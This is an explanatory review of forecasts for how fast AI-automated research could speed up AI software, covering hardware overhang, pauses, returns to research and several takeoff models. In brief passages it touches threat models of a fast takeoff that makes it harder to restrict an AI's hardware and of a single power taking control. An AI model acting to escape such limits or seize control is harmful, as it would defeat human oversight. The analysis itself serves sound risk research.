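In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a project with human-level AI might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. Participants in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, doubted that this opportunity would still exist by then. One argued that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, developers would already be using a lot of it before they reached human-level AI. Another suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier ones that it fails completely until it suddenly works. But then the sudden discovery would be the cause of the rapid progress, and its suddenness would still need an explanation.

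Events since then support the doubters. Rising rental prices suggest that few chips are idle, and OpenAI could not have increased its computing power a hundredfold even with every AI chip in the world. An overhang of unused chips like the one Bostrom and Muehlhauser described therefore can't supply the gain today.

But the objection applies only to unused chips. A chip that runs inefficient software all day can do a hundred times as much with better software. The gain would also free some chips for other work. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and the other half for training and experiments. After a hundredfold gain in inference efficiency, it could meet the same demand with 0.5% of its chips and nearly double the number it uses for training and experiments. Lower prices would probably attract more customers, and serving them would take up some of the freed chips.

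A hundredfold gain would also let many more organisations train models that only the largest companies can train now. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $430 million. With a hundredth of the compute, it would cost $4.3 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers an overhang undesirable on balance because it might let small or poorly funded teams build superintelligent AI. One possible remedy is for large, well-funded developers to invest heavily in hardware so that one of them builds it first, but the paper concedes that this could speed up AI development and increase the overall risk.

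Bostrom saw the effects as mixed. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, summarises his view that a larger overhang makes an intelligence explosion faster. This leaves people less time to respond and makes it harder to restrict how much hardware an AI can reach. It also gives a better chance to small projects, which he expected to take less care over safety. But a faster explosion makes it more likely that a single power ends up in control, which Bostrom counted as a possible advantage because it could prevent dangerous competition.

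### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

Overhang is also an argument against pausing AI development. If companies stopped training stronger models while chips and algorithms kept improving, the companies could make a large jump when the pause ended. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff afterwards. Bostrom makes a similar point and adds that society would have had less chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them.

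*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models such a pause mathematically. Computing power grows at a rate γ, and a laboratory pauses at time z for a period δ. The research capacity that it gives up is

C = e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

It follows that an ability the laboratory would have reached at time t₀ now arrives at time t, where

e^(γt) = e^(γt₀) + C

Suppose compute triples every year and the laboratory pauses for six months after the first year. It resumes with 1.7 times the compute it had when it stopped, so it progresses 1.7 times as fast. An ability due at the end of the second year arrives about two and a half months late, and one due at the end of the third year arrives less than a month late. The laboratory makes up most of the lost time but never gets ahead of its original schedule.

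In the model, part of the risk comes from the time a laboratory spends with a system at each level of ability, and catching up quickly after a pause shortens that time. An early pause can therefore reduce the total risk even though an overhang builds up. A late pause increases it, because the laboratory waits with a more dangerous system and has fewer stages left at which to save time. In one worked case, a pause that begins after 12.8 months leaves the total risk unchanged.

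That result assumes the risk of moving to a higher level is proportional to speed, so moving twice as fast for half as long carries the same total risk. If faster progress makes mistakes disproportionately likely, the rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit of even an early pause. This assumption is explicit in the model, which includes no evidence for it.

The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. A rule might forbid only large training runs and allow smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines what fraction of past innovations developers could have made under various limits on compute, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, developers would keep finding better methods during the pause. But the largest past gains may have come from methods that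 show their value only at large scale, and developers would struggle to identify such methods without large runs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using a model in which algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need compute. If growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. In that case, a pause that also limited the supply of chips would slow software progress and leave less of an overhang. This result assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, because the model lets software improve only as fast as growing compute allows.

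The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed the same size. If both rates continued during a ban on larger runs, potential effective compute would grow about 5.7-fold a year, and a hundredfold overhang would take roughly two years and eight months to build up. A pause of a few months would produce a much smaller overhang. If the pause also stopped new chips and most experiments, there would be hardly any overhang, but governments would then have to control the sale and use of chips as well as the largest training runs.

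## When AI research done by AI would speed itself up

A hundredfold gain in efficiency would let existing chips do more of any kind of work, including the AI research that leads to further gains. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more research. Progress speeds up only if the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount each new gain requires.

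Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from full automation, when AI systems can do every task in AI software research, and assume that the supply of chips stays fixed from then on.

### Two AI workforces

Eth and Davidson's simplest example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows. They call this a fizzle.

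Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first still takes two months, but the second needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Improvements get harder to find in this example too, but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months, but progress would run into physical limits before then.

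### The condition for acceleration

The general version uses one number, the returns to research, r. Let S be all the research effort so far and A the efficiency of AI software, both set to 1 at the moment of full automation. Then

A = S^r

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply S by 2^(1/r), which is 2.7 at r = 0.7 and 1.6 at r = 1.5. Since S grows by the same factor during every doubling, the work needed for a doubling also grows by that factor from one to the next. Meanwhile, the fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers as before. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in the workforce gives

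length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above one, each doubling is shorter than the last. This is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly one, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below one, growth slows because each doubling takes longer than the last. The two examples with papers correspond to r of about 0.6 and 1.7. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days at r = 3, but 41, 55 and 74 days at r = 0.7.

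Eth and Davidson also count gains in ability as software doublings. An improvement is one doubling if it raises AI research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Their formula ignores duplicated work among researchers. Accounting for it would bring both the explosion and the fizzle closer to steady exponential growth.

### How long a hundredfold gain would take

If the first of the 6.64 doublings in a hundredfold gain takes d months, and each one takes q times as long as the one before, the total time is

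t = d × (1 − q^6.64) / (1 − q)

When r = 1, q is also 1 and the time is 6.64 × d. The table gives the results for several values of r.

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 100× if the first doubling takes 1 month | Time to 100× if it takes 6 months | Longest first doubling that allows 100× within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 months | 107 months | 20 days |
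| 1 | 1 | 6.6 months | 40 months | 55 days |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3.8 months | 23 months | 96 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.6 months | 15 months | 142 days |

An explosion doesn't have to be quick. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. If the first doubling after automation took that long, a hundredfold gain would take more than a year even at r = 3. Raising r further would save less and less time, because even with unlimited returns, each doubling would still take half as long as the last.

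Progress can be extremely fast even if it fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes three days and r = 0.9. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the formula still gives a hundredfold gain after 25 days. So r determines whether progress accelerates, while the time to a hundredfold gain depends at least as much on how fast research is going when the loop begins.

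The table probably understates how much r matters, because r also affects the first doubling. At r = 0.7, doubling efficiency takes 1.7 times as much research as everyone had done up to then, compared with 0.6 times at r = 1.5. The same AI workforce would therefore need nearly three times as long to double efficiency the first time at r = 0.7.

Eth and Davidson chose a first doubling of one month mainly for illustration. They expect automation to cut the time efficiency takes to double from six months to one or two, and more capable AI to speed up progress further. They expect this because the AI workforce would be so large. The computing power needed to train a frontier model can afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people research AI software,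 most of them not working on frontier models.

Cutting the doubling time from six months to one requires research to move six times as fast. If output rises with the number of workers to the power of 0.7, as Greenblatt assumes, that takes about 13 times as many equally good researchers. Millions of AI copies would be more than enough if each could match a top human researcher, but the first systems might manage that only by thinking for a very long time. Eth and Davidson give the example of systems that need thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. The first doubling might therefore not be much faster than today's, although later efficiency gains would reduce the computing power these systems need.

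### The evidence on r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers publishing in the field and found a median r of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution under constraints), 1.6 for the data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson give the image-recognition result the most weight because it is closest to modern AI.

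They also compare the median improvement in algorithms of all kinds, 28% a year on large problems, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of about 4, but they advise against putting much trust in it, because the number of American programmers is a very indirect measure of the work that went into any particular algorithm.

Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r because these figures leave out some gains. Post-training and faster ways of running models could increase r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess becomes 1 to 4. A newer estimate for language models, cited by GovAI, falls within that range. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r at 1.89 in 2025, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21.

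All these estimates come from years in which researchers had increasing computing power for experiments. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would not be available if hardware stayed fixed. After allowing for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2. If the first doubling takes one month, a hundredfold gain takes about three months at the top of that range and more than eight years at the bottom. The evidence therefore makes an explosion plausible but does not show that one is likely.

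The value of r will also fall eventually, because algorithms can only get so good on a fixed set of chips. At that limit, more research would bring no gain. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They infer that an explosion is more likely the sooner full automation arrives, because researchers will have used up fewer of the possible improvements by then.

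### The time for one trip round the loop

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studies the same feedback with a more general equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he begins with the standard economic model, in which efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work, and β is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. The exponent exceeds one when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r > 1 because r equals λ/β in this notation. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, so his values are not comparable with those of Eth and Davidson.

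Ord objects that the equation treats every small improvement as if it went straight back into research, when developers first have to build, train or install something. He calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, efficiency cannot approach infinity by a fixed date, however large each improvement is, though it can still grow faster than an exponential.

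This doesn't rule out a hundredfold gain, which doesn't need infinite growth, but it does limit the number of chances to improve. If each generation takes three months, a company completes four in a year, and each has to bring a 3.2-fold gain to reach a hundredfold. In six months it completes only two, and each has to bring a tenfold gain. Shorter loops exist, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around itself within seconds, but Ord thinks such quick changes would soon stop producing gains unless the underlying model changed too.

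He finds it plausible that automation would first speed up growth by shortening the generation time, and that growth would then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate before levelling off. On such a path, a hundredfold gain could arrive within months during either the speed-up or the steady phase. He also warns that nobody can tell from a short record whether growth is on course to become infinite. If an AI system's ability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, progress would be speeding up, but that pattern could continue forever without the ability becoming infinite.

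Ord also thinks that much of this literature models the wrong thing. If A stands only for efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers that never become more able, which he considers closer to a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. Because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence, he treats the result as something like a lower bound. Tadepalli models ability and efficiency separately and reaches a less favourable conclusion, because both have to improve fast enough.

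### Why more copies are not enough

In the standard model, a large enough number of less able researchers can replace any great one. Tadepalli's example in the GovAI paper is that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, so he divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do some of them while only people can do the rest.

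In Tadepalli's model, α is capability, the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency refers only to inference compute. He also counts getting better at a task the system could already do as an efficiency gain, because the system gets more useful work from the same chips. Capability and efficiency rise as AI technology advances, while the number of human researchers and the amount of inference compute stay fixed.

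The tasks depend on one another. A number σ between 0 and 1 describes how far more work on one task can make up for less work on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, total research output can reach at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do half of the tasks, the maximum output is about six times what the human researchers could produce alone. If it can do 90%, the maximum is about 370 times. If σ were zero, so that no task could make up for another, the maximums would be two and ten times. Efficiency gains bring output closer to the maximum but don't raise it. Without gains in capability, progress eventually slows because everything has to wait for the people doing the remaining tasks.

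Capability gains without efficiency gains also fail to make AI research keep speeding itself up, but for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 1,000. However many tasks the AI learns to do, total output cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers, because the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. As ideas get harder to find, the progress made by a workforce of fixed size slows.

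GovAI therefore defines a separate return for each kind of gain. Efficiency returns measure how many times the AI labour available from a fixed amount of compute doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns measure how many times the ceiling on research output doubles for the same increase in effort. A software intelligence explosion requires both to be above one, and in the long run the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates.

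### Estimating the two returns

Past growth rates give estimates of both returns. The formulas use logarithmic rates, in which a rate of 0.69 a year means one doubling. Tadepalli's 2.5-fold yearly growth in efficiency is a rate of 0.92, and research staff at leading laboratories grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Efficiency returns are therefore

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that progress needs to sustain itself.

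Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He then asks how much research work lies in tasks of different lengths. From tasks that people completed for METR, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The number 1.31 in the formula represents this relationship:

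(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Unrounded inputs give 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate looks well above one, but Tadepalli fitted the 1.31 to just 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. When he included every task longer than an hour, that value fell to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead would have nearly the same effect, and making both changes would reduce them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

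To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. The median efficiency return was still 1.07, but the median capability return was only 2.01, because the ranges include many values less favourable than his central ones. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

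The 49% depends on which studies Tadepalli included and how much weight he gave them, and GovAI makes clear that it is not the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

### Efficiency growth decides most of the result

None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. In the distribution Tadepalli used, efficiency grows less than about 1.9-fold a year in the slowest fifth and more than about 3.6-fold in the fastest. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%.

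Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree widely, and so do the efficiency returns they imply. The threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training would give returns of about 1.3, and the sixfold rate for frontier models would give about 2.1. Both rates describe training, while Tadepalli's model depends on the efficiency of running AI researchers. Both also come from years of rapid growth in compute. For training runs that stay the same size, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every 13 months, which would give returns of only about 0.7.

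The choice of studies matters even within Tadepalli's own average. One of his three training estimates counts only improvements that don't depend on scale and implies growth of 9% a year. That estimate has a sixth of the total weight, but without it the average would give efficiency returns of about 1.26.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff at the leading laboratories more than doubled each year, but GovAI also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23%. Using that slower rate would raise the estimated efficiency returns above four. Counting compute for experiments as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill did, would lower them to 0.8. The leading laboratories probably account for most frontier progress, so their staff are a better measure than the whole sector's, but these laboratories also use ideas from outside.

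Even if both returns are slightly above one, a hundredfold gain could take years. Eth and Davidson's formula gives about 53 months, using Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 and a first doubling of nine months, which matches his rate of efficiency growth. Without acceleration, the gain would take 60 months. Full automation would probably make the first doubling much shorter, but Tadepalli does not estimate by how much.

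### What Tadepalli leaves out

Tadepalli's model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. He says it leaves out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments. If compute for either ran short, progress could stall even with both returns above one. He describes the model as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not a full account of compute's role.

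Other omissions could make an explosion seem less likely than it is. If AI became better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study, GovAI's model would treat that only as higher efficiency on one task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of the acceleration. The model also leaves some work for people, however advanced AI becomes. Tadepalli says full automation would require a different model, and full automation is where Eth and Davidson begin.

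## How long a hundredfold gain takes in the takeoff models

Eth and Davidson's formula gives a date only if someone supplies the length of the first doubling after full automation. Other forecasters have estimated that length and the rest of the process, and built models that turn their assumptions into a timetable. They don't report the time to a hundredfold gain, but their published numbers can be used to estimate it roughly.

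### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The most detailed model of this kind is Davidson and Houlden's, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assume that from then on the company gets no more chips and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

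In the simulation, software efficiency doubles repeatedly, and each doubling takes a different time from the last:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

As before, progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above one. The new number, p, measures how much extra researchers help when working at the same time. At the median value of 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.23 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. A low p makes both explosions and fizzles milder. At r = 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, compared with 63% in Eth and Davidson's version. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after full automation.

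The simulation also reduces r by a fixed amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. Progress can therefore accelerate at first and slow down later.

### Choosing the speed-up and the returns

Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They draw partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who thought that automation on this scale would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so with chips fixed, software would have to improve ten times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. When the same researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of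 28.

Another survey asked researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down. They said 40%, which implies a 21-fold speed-up under some further assumptions. An economic formula gives a 15-fold speed-up. In this formula, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of these estimates because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

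Their estimate of r starts from the 1.4 that Epoch AI measured for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after pre-training. They lower it to 3 because the supply of compute for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer make the easy discoveries that come whenever larger machines become available. They then subtract 0.5 for the progress they expect by 2030, since later improvements should be harder to find.

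The resulting median is 1.2, and they use a range from a third of that to three times that, or 0.4 to 3.6. They give equal probability to equal proportional steps within this range, so r starts above one in about 58% of runs. That share depends on the range they chose. If they had skipped the last subtraction and put the same spread around 1.7, it would have been about 74%.

### How far software could improve

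The third main assumption is how much more efficient software could become before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP, while a person uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. The gap is four orders of magnitude, but both figures are uncertain, so they use a range of two to six.

They then ask how much better than a person a machine could learn. The largest potential gain comes from training on more data. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, but at one data point a second it takes in only about 10⁹ data points in thirty years. The Chinchilla results suggest that a network of that size should get about 20 tokens for each parameter, or two million times as much data. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute.

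| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the network | 10× to 100,000× |
| Studying only what matters for AI research | 3× to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the advantages that make some people abler than others | 3× to 10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3× to 30× |
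| Direct exchange of information between AI systems | 3× to 10× |

Multiplying the lower figures together gives about four orders of magnitude, and the upper ones about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper total to ten, partly because some of the items may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They concede that such a gain would be far larger than any measured in training efficiency. The largest they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

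A hundredfold gain is two orders of magnitude, well within even the low end of this range. The limit matters much more for forecasts of million- or billionfold gains. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If they are right, it would end after a tenfold gain, and developers would need more chips to reach a hundredfold gain.

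### From "years of progress" to a hundredfold gain

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, with better software and more computing power together raising effective compute about tenfold a year. Two years of progress is therefore a hundredfold gain, and three years is a thousandfold gain. With chips fixed, software has to supply the whole gain, so a hundredfold gain requires as much software progress as used to take four years.

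The simulation measures software by how many extra AI researchers would be equally useful. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months, while training efficiency alone has doubled every six. On this measure, a hundredfold gain in effective compute corresponds to 16 doublings of software.

At eight times the recent pace, four years of software progress takes six months. If r starts at 1.2, the doublings become slightly shorter and the total falls to about five months. The table gives the times for other values. All times are counted from full automation and assume that p is 0.3 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away.

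| Initial speed-up | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9 years | 20 months | 11 months |
| 8× | 27 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 32× | 7 months | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |

The initial doubling time of three months may be too short, because it comes from years when developers were adding chips. Davidson and Houlden reduce r for this reason but leave the doubling time unchanged. If training efficiency doubles only every 13 months when training runs stay the same size, as the evidence on scale-dependent methods suggests, the times in the table would slightly more than double.

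### The results and their main condition

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the speed-up, r, p and the limit at random from their ranges. They also tried a variation in which developers have to train new models from scratch as the software improves, and another in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation.

| Share of runs with | Main version | With retraining | With a gradual start |
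|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 19% | 32% |

Any run with a thousandfold gain in four months also has a hundredfold gain in that time, so the chance of a hundredfold gain in four months is at least 41%. The chance of one within a year is at least 57%. Both figures are for the fastest four months or year of each run, and that period may begin some time after full automation. Davidson and Houlden recommend rounding the figures to 40% and 60%.

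Retraining changes little because Davidson and Houlden let training runs get shorter as progress accelerates. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, developers use one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of a run. The gradual start makes large gains more likely, mainly because it begins earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

All these percentages assume that full automation has already happened, so they don't measure how likely it is or when it will come. Someone who gives automation a 25% chance of happening by a certain date, and accepts the 40% chance of a hundredfold gain in the four months after it, should put only about a 10% chance on both. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress after automation.

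### An earlier start

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, Davidson modelled a longer stretch of progress. It runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when AI could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

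In a simple calculation with human researchers alone, the effective compute of the largest training run grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff took eight years. Modeling the obstacles more fully raised that to 12 years, and then including help from partly automated research lowered it to five. A five-year takeoff implies an average of 2.5 years for each hundredfold gain, though progress would be slower at the beginning and faster near the end.

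When he drew the assumptions at random, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, and a tenth of the runs took less than about 10 months. The fastest runs usually combined a small gap with a large supply of chips that companies could move into the biggest training run. They therefore relied partly on a gain a company can make only once.

Davidson also thought that less than a year would separate AI that matches human professionals from AI that greatly surpasses them. He reasoned that automation would increase the research effort on software more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If progress also sped up tenfold, a hundredfold gain would take eight months. He later expected extra labour to speed up progress less, but he also expected progress to start from a faster pace.

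### Five orders of magnitude in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated research to produce a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade of progress would be a 100,000-fold gain. At a steady rate over twelve months, efficiency would rise a hundredfold about every five months.

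He starts from the number of chips he expected companies to have by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, and could soon run them at many times human speed. A leading laboratory had a few hundred people doing this work. He concludes that research effort would grow at least a millionfold, but assumes that progress would speed up only tenfold, mainly because experiments would still need compute.

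Aschenbrenner assumes that extra labour helps less than Davidson and Houlden do. His tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in labour implies that output grows with labour to the power of about 0.17, while their eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a power of about 0.31. His forecast is still aggressive because he assumes a much larger workforce and expects the faster pace to last for at least five orders of magnitude.

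He answers the objection that ideas get harder to find by pointing to the size of that workforce. The number of researchers needed to sustain progress has grown far less than a millionfold, so he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the new workforce were just large enough to keep the old pace. This is a good argument for an initial burst, but a weaker one for a full year of tenfold progress. For the full year, he relies on his reading of the evidence on returns and on his expectation that a field that has just gained five orders of magnitude can gain five more.

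The two forecasts are closer than they first appear. With median parameter values, Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a gain of a little over four orders of magnitude in the first year, and progress is already slowing by the end of that year.

### A model built around research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues, measures the feedback differently. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose useful experiments and learn from them. The takeoff begins with an automated coder, which can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. People still choose the research directions until AI can do so as well as the best human researcher.

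After that point, coding matters less because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run, so faster progress depends on getting more out of each one. In the median case, better taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, since each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs, compared with the 58% in which Davidson and Houlden's r starts above one.

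Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, the AI Futures Project's includes growth in the chip supply, so a takeoff can be quick even when progress from software alone would slow down. With Lifland's settings, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

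The step to superintelligence probably involves much more than a hundredfold gain. In this model, the gap between a superintelligence and the best people is twice the gap between the best people and a median professional. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might produce AI researchers that exceed the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. It would also provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. If ability rises steadily with each order of magnitude, superintelligence would take about a 10,000-fold gain. A takeoff of less than a year would easily include a hundredfold gain, and so would some slower ones.

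The latest version, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, simulates the training of the leading model. Software improvements now take effect only after developers train a model that uses them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden found that retraining had almost no effect, probably because they allowed training runs to shrink as research sped up.

Brendan Halstead, who contributed forecasts for the first time, also made a quarter of his runs take at least six months to get from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work, to allow for delays the model doesn't include. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves, which pushes toward a faster takeoff. All the new forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so any delay from regulation or a voluntary pause would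 add to the forecast times.

### The assumptions side by side

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts start at different points. Davidson's 2023 forecast includes years of partial automation, while his later one starts after that period.

| Model | Starting point | Speed-up in research | Returns to further research | Limit | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
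| Open Philanthropy (Davidson, 2023) | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Grows as AI automates more tasks | Improvements get harder to find | Run stops at full automation | 2.5 years on average, in the best-guess case |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Full automation of AI research | 8×, with a range of 2× to 32× | r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 5 months at the median values |
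| Situational Awareness (Aschenbrenner) | Full automation, with about 100 million AI researchers | 10× | High enough to sustain the pace for a year | At least 5 orders of magnitude | 5 months |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Full automation of coding | Depends on coding, taste and chips | Doublings get shorter from taste alone in 38% of runs | Included, with little effect on most takeoffs | Probably under a year in at least 26% of runs |

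The agreement on five months is weak evidence because it follows from two guesses that automation would make research about eight to ten times faster, and because Aschenbrenner and Davidson draw on much of the same earlier work.

### Whether the odds mean anything

One critic of Davidson and Houlden's paper complained that its statistics make guesses look like evidence. The critic asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits hardly restrict the answer. The critic expected casual readers to overestimate how much was known about the size of an intelligence explosion because the paper was long and included a simulation.

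Davidson replied that the model itself is only four lines of code. The paper is long because he and Houlden tried to estimate each input in several ways, and the simulation works out what those estimates imply. Publishing the formula also lets other people put in their own numbers. He accepted that the limit was especially speculative, since he had based parts of it on experts' guesses, and agreed that a wider range would be reasonable. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's opening description of its forecast.

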